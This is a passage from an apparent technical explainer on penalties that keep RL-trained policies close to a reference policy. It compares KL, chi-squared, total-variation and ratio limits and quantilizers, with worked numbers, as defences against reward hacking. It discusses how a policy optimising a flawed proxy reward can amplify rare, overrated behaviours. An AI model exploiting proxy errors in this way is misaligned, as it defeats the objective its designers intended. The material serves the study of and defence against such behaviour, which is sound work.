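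If β = 0.05 and the proxy overrates a one-in-a-million response by 0.5 points, the guaranteed reward falls by only 0.001. An error of 1 point lowers it by 0.31, and an error of 2 points by 1.31. The guaranteed reward falls very little until the error reaches β log(1/p), which is 0.69 points when p is one in a million, and then falls by nearly one point for each further point of error. At the same threshold, a one-in-a-million behaviour becomes as common as all other behaviour combined.

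If the error is normally distributed under the reference, with mean zero and standard deviation s, it lowers the guarantee by s²/(2β). For s = 0.1, that is 0.1 points at β = 0.05 and 0.5 points at β = 0.01. If the error is heavy-tailed, the reduction is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. A designer who knew the distribution of errors could use this bound to choose β, but the rare errors that dominate the average are the hardest to measure.

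Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had proved a similar result for entropy regularisation and extended it to changes in the environment. In one test, they trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained without entropy regularisation always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the entropy-regularised agent took many routes and often got past it.

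Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee for changed environments requires training on a different, pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of the original one. They say that entropy-regularised training isn't robust for the reward it is trained on, and that robustness requires a fairly large entropy bonus. Brekelmans and colleagues trace part of this difficulty to using an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. Both give the same best policy, but they differ by a constant, which changes the value the policy is guaranteed to achieve. With the KL penalty, the guarantee always covers the original reward, and a higher β extends it to larger errors.

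*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves, conversely, that for any set of possible rewards, there is a single reward for which entropy-regularised training gives a policy with the best worst case over the set. But the proof constructs that reward from the logarithm of the policy, so one has to find the policy first.

### Penalties that treat rare behaviour more strictly

The KL divergence needed to raise a behaviour to 50% probability grows only with the logarithm of how rare the behaviour was under the reference policy. With other measures of closeness, the amount needed depends on rarity very differently.

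| Measure of closeness | From 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in a million | From 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 2.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| χ² divergence | 249 | 250,000 | 250 million |
| Largest probability ratio | 500 | 500,000 | 500 million |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. An increase in an action's probability counts the same however rare the action was under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the proxy reward gain probability, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

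The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the reference's average of (π/π_ref − 1)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it limits how much a policy can increase its mean reward error:

increase in mean error ≤ √(χ² × variance of the error under the reference)

This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as the variance is finite. In the earlier example, where the error exceeded t with probability 1/t³, the variance is 0.75. A policy with a χ² divergence of 1 can therefore increase the mean error by at most 0.87, whereas a limit on KL did not bound the increase at all.

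*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this kind of bound to define and prevent reward hacking. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the reference's. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the reference, one can show that

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

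If r = 0.9, χ² = 1 and the proxy reward rises by 0.8 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.40 standard deviations. If r = 0.5, the same χ² and proxy gain don't guarantee any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the corresponding penalty strength as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. To use this formula, a designer must estimate r by measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

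The χ² divergence in *Correlated Proxies* compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action there, not just their action probabilities. This matters when one decision affects everything that follows. Suppose an agent begins a 1,000-step episode with an action the reference takes once in 1,000 times, then copies the reference exactly. Its average KL divergence per action is only 0.007 nats, but it spends nearly the whole episode in states the reference rarely reaches, so the χ² divergence between their state distributions is close to 1,000.

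*Correlated Proxies* estimates the divergence between the states the two policies visit by training a network to tell their behaviour apart. In all of its test environments, penalising this divergence gave a higher true reward than penalising divergence between action probabilities, and χ² penalties were less sensitive to their strength than KL penalties. The estimate is probably least reliable for states that the reference almost never visits, because there are few examples of them to learn from.

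*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies a χ² penalty to learning from a fixed set of human preferences and bounds how far the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy. With a well-chosen β and an accurate enough class of models, the bound grows with the square root of a number that measures how poorly the data cover the comparison policy. The guarantee is therefore strong when the data cover that policy well, and it weakens as the policy relies more on responses missing from the data.

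A quantilizer limits the probability ratio directly. It ranks the reference's responses by proxy reward and samples only from the top fraction f, keeping their relative probabilities, so no response becomes more than 1/f times as likely as under the reference. The expected harm that the proxy doesn't measure is therefore at most 1/f times the reference's, whatever the proxy's errors. Cohen and colleagues cite work on this method by Taylor (2016), Everitt et al. (2017) and Carey (2019).

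With f = 1%, a quantilizer makes no response more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs at most once in 10,000 responses. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is log 100, or 4.6 nats, and its χ² divergence is 99. A KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow another policy to show the same behaviour 38% of the time, and a χ² limit of 99 would allow about 1%. Best-of-n sampling also caps the ratio, because it makes no response more than n times as likely.

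The cap restricts good behaviour just as strictly. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with f = 1% can raise its success rate to at most 10%. The cap also has to apply to the whole episode rather than to each token. If each token can become twice as likely, a 20-token text can become about a million times as likely.
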